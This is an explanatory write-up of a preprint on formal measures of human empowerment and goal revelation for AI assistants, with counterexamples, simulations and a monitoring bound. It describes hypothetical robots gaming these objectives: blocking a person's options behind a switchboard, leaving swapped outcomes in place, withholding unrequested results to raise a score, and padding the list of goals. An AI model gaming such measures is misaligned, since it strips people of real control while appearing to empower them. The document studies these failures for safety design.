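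The result also holds if only the final state counts, as in the original definition, rather than the whole course of events. The person can then leave the board in 64 different arrangements (6 bits), while with the rooms open they can end in five places (2.32 bits).

A robot that maximised realised influence, measured by directed information, would instead open the rooms if the person kept trying to enter them. With the switchboard and the rooms blocked, those attempts would have no effect, so the directed information would be zero, compared with 2 bits with the rooms open. But if the person gave up and flipped switches at random, the directed information with the switchboard could reach 9 bits. The person might also use the switches to signal which room they wanted, which would raise goal revelation to as much as 2 bits but leave them locked out.

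Individual power favours the open rooms here because the list of goals contains only the four rooms. If designers treated every state as a goal, as Heitzig and Potham suggest, each arrangement of the switches would also be a goal. Ignoring the discount, the switchboard would then give the person 6 bits of individual power and the open rooms would give 2.32, so an AI that maximised this version would also block the rooms. Measuring goals instead of influence prevents the failure only if someone has already decided that the switches don't matter.

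### Swapped outcomes

The other counterexample has two equally likely goals and an interface that, 90% of the time, delivers the goal the person pursues. The remaining 10% of the time, it fails in the same way for both goals. An observer learns the goal when the interface delivers it and nothing when the interface fails, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

Suppose the outcomes are swapped, so that pursuing either goal delivers the other, and the person behaves as before. An observer who knows about the swap still learns the goal 90% of the time, so revelation is still 0.9 bits. The success rate falls from 90% to zero, which lowers the attainment floor from 0.53 bits to zero.

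Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove the general case. When the candidate goals are equally likely, revelation depends on the collection of results that pursuing them would produce, and reshuffling which goal leads to which result leaves that collection unchanged. Revelation alone therefore cannot guarantee any success, since 0.9 bits is compatible with a success rate of either 90% or zero. An assistant rewarded for making a person's goals visible in events would have no reason to correct such a reshuffling.

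Their proposed correction is to reward capability, which falls sharply under such a swap. This requires an accurate prediction of how the person would behave, whereas Reddy and colleagues' remedy for swapped keys relies on people giving noisier commands when the controls are confusing. The proof holds the person's behaviour fixed, but a person who noticed the swap could start asking for the opposite of what they wanted. This would return their success rate to 90%, much as participants in the cursor experiment learned to use a reversed mouse. An AI that wrongly assumed the person had noticed would calculate a high capability and leave the swap in place.

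### How often the measures agree

Those two examples are deliberately extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 50,000 randomly generated states, in 1,000 groups of 50. In each state, the person has eight actions and five possible outcomes, and each action leads to each outcome with a random probability. Each outcome is a candidate goal. The person acts only once and always picks the action most likely to achieve their goal.

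| Quantity | Average |
|---|---|
| Individual power | 1.228 bits |
| Empowerment | 0.585 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0.497 bits |
| Attainment floor | 0.274 bits |

The individual power corresponds to a success rate of roughly 47%, compared with 20% by chance. Goal revelation was about 85% of the person's empowerment, and the floor guaranteed a little over half of that. The four quantities in the chain were in the right order in every state. This mainly tests the code, because the proof already covers these cases.

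An observer would start with 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal and still have 1.82 bits after seeing the outcome. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues divide the remainder into two parts. Aliasing is the uncertainty left because several goals produce the same behaviour. If a hundred goals produced only two kinds of behaviour, an observer could learn at most 1 bit about the goal from events. Ambiguity is the uncertainty left because different behaviour can have the same result. In these random states, ambiguity accounted for 1.69 bits and aliasing for 0.14.

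To see whether the measures would lead to the same recommendations, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ranked the 50 states in each group by each measure. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Measures compared | Kendall's τ | Same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.751 | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and attainment floor | 0.619 | 41.8% |
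| Empowerment and attainment floor | 0.581 | Not reported |

The attainment floor and individual power put about 88% of pairs of states in the same order (τ = 0.751). Ruiz-Serra and colleagues liken the agreement on the best state to a coin flip, a rate far better than chance here, because two random choices among 50 states would match only 2% of the time. The disagreements were also small, since the state with the highest attainment floor had, on average, more goal revelation than 96% of the states in its group. Agreement weakened as the number of actions and goals grew. Between empowerment and revelation, τ fell from 0.863 with three goals and four actions to 0.700 with eight goals and twelve actions.

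The experiment's design favours agreement, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out. Every outcome is a goal, so there are no irrelevant switches. The person also knows what each action is likely to do, so nothing is swapped. Adding irrelevant switches or a swap could reduce the corresponding agreement to zero. The experiment also picks the best of 50 states drawn at random. An AI that could rearrange its surroundings would search far more possibilities for the highest-scoring one, and would be more likely to find a switchboard.

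### A floor for monitoring

The attainment floor requires knowing how well a person would do with goals they may never have held. No record of real events can show that. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derive another lower bound on goal revelation, the satisfaction floor, from two averages that a company could estimate from logs of how people use its system. P is the share of sessions in which the user's goal comes about. K is the average number of goals on the list that a session satisfies, whether or not the user was pursuing them. The chance that a session satisfies a goal picked at random is then q = K/N, and

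I(G; W | s) ≥ P · log₂(P/q) + (1 − P) · log₂((1 − P)/(1 − q)).

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the success rate people achieve by pursuing a goal and the rate they would get by chance. The proof reduces everything that happened in a session to whether it satisfied the goal. Discarding the other details cannot increase the divergence, so the result is a lower bound. Goals may overlap, so stopping for coffee while pursuing another goal doesn't have to count as a failure.

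The table gives invented figures for a system with ten equally likely goals.

| Success rate (P) | Goals satisfied per session (K) | Satisfaction floor |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 3.32 bits |
| 80% | 2 | 1.20 bits |
| 50% | 2 | 0.32 bits |
| 20% | 2 | 0 bits |
| 0% | 2 | 0.32 bits |
| 100% | 10 | 0 bits |

If the success rate falls from 80% to 50%, the floor drops from 1.20 bits to 0.32, and the company might take this as a warning that its users are losing control. But the floor is also 0.32 bits for a system that always delivers something other than what the user wants. In the example of the swapped outcomes, the floor is higher at a success rate of zero (0.86 bits) than at 90% (0.65 bits). Anyone using the floor as a monitor would therefore also have to check whether P is above or below q. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that this comparison shows the direction of the departure from chance.

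The last row has the opposite problem. A system that satisfies all ten goals in every session gives users everything they want but scores zero, because what happens no longer depends on what they want. If the company trained the system to raise the satisfaction floor, the system could go from zero to the maximum by withholding everything the user had not asked for. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues reject such training because rewarding a system for its score on any measure corrupts that measure. They offer the satisfaction floor only for monitoring, as one way to track the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues warn about.

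Even as a monitor, the measure requires more than a log, because someone has to list the goals, decide where each session begins and ends, and label which goals it satisfied. Estimating P also requires knowing which goal each user was pursuing, and empowerment was supposed to make that unnecessary. If the monitor inferred the goal from the outcome, it would count every session as a success. The success rate could also rise while people's options shrank, if they stopped asking for things the system never delivers.

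### Limits of the proofs

These results all concern one person, so they do not cover harm to a bystander of the kind Yang and colleagues found. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the theorem as a base case for the case of several people whose different goals all affect one course of events, which nobody has yet worked out. They assume that the person, the robot and the observer can all see the full state of the world, and that the person keeps a single goal throughout each window. Each window has a fixed length, so the theorem does not cover goals without a deadline, such as never losing one's savings. The theorem also compares scores at one moment, whereas a working assistant would add up scores over all the states it passes through, which could change which policy it prefers.

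The attainment floor applies to the person as the robot models them, and to the real person only as far as the model is accurate. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest that the guarantee could extend to real people if the model were refined through interaction and its error had a known limit, but they do not prove this.

The paper is a preprint. One author developed the questions and candidate results in a long exchange with Anthropic's Claude, which then drafted the text, carried out the derivations and wrote the code. The author steered the revisions and edited the prose, and separate sessions of Claude and Google's Gemini looked for errors. All three authors take full responsibility for the result. Models that resemble each other may overlook the same mistake, so this checking does not replace independent review. A reader can recompute the two counterexamples with a pocket calculator, and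 the proof of the chain is short and relies on established theorems. The simulation's averages depend on the code, which the authors have published.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that empowerment, goal revelation or individual power is a safe objective by itself, and they acknowledge that a robot that maximised individual power could game the choice of goals it counts. In the switchboard example, a robot with any say over the list of goals could add ones that are easy to satisfy, such as arrangements of switches, and raise the person's score without opening any rooms. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list from what language models have learned about people's goals in general. This would make it harder to fill the list with switch arrangements, but the list would depend on how the models represent what people want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues announce a companion paper, apparently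 not yet public, that studies this kind of gaming and proposes a design change to prevent it.
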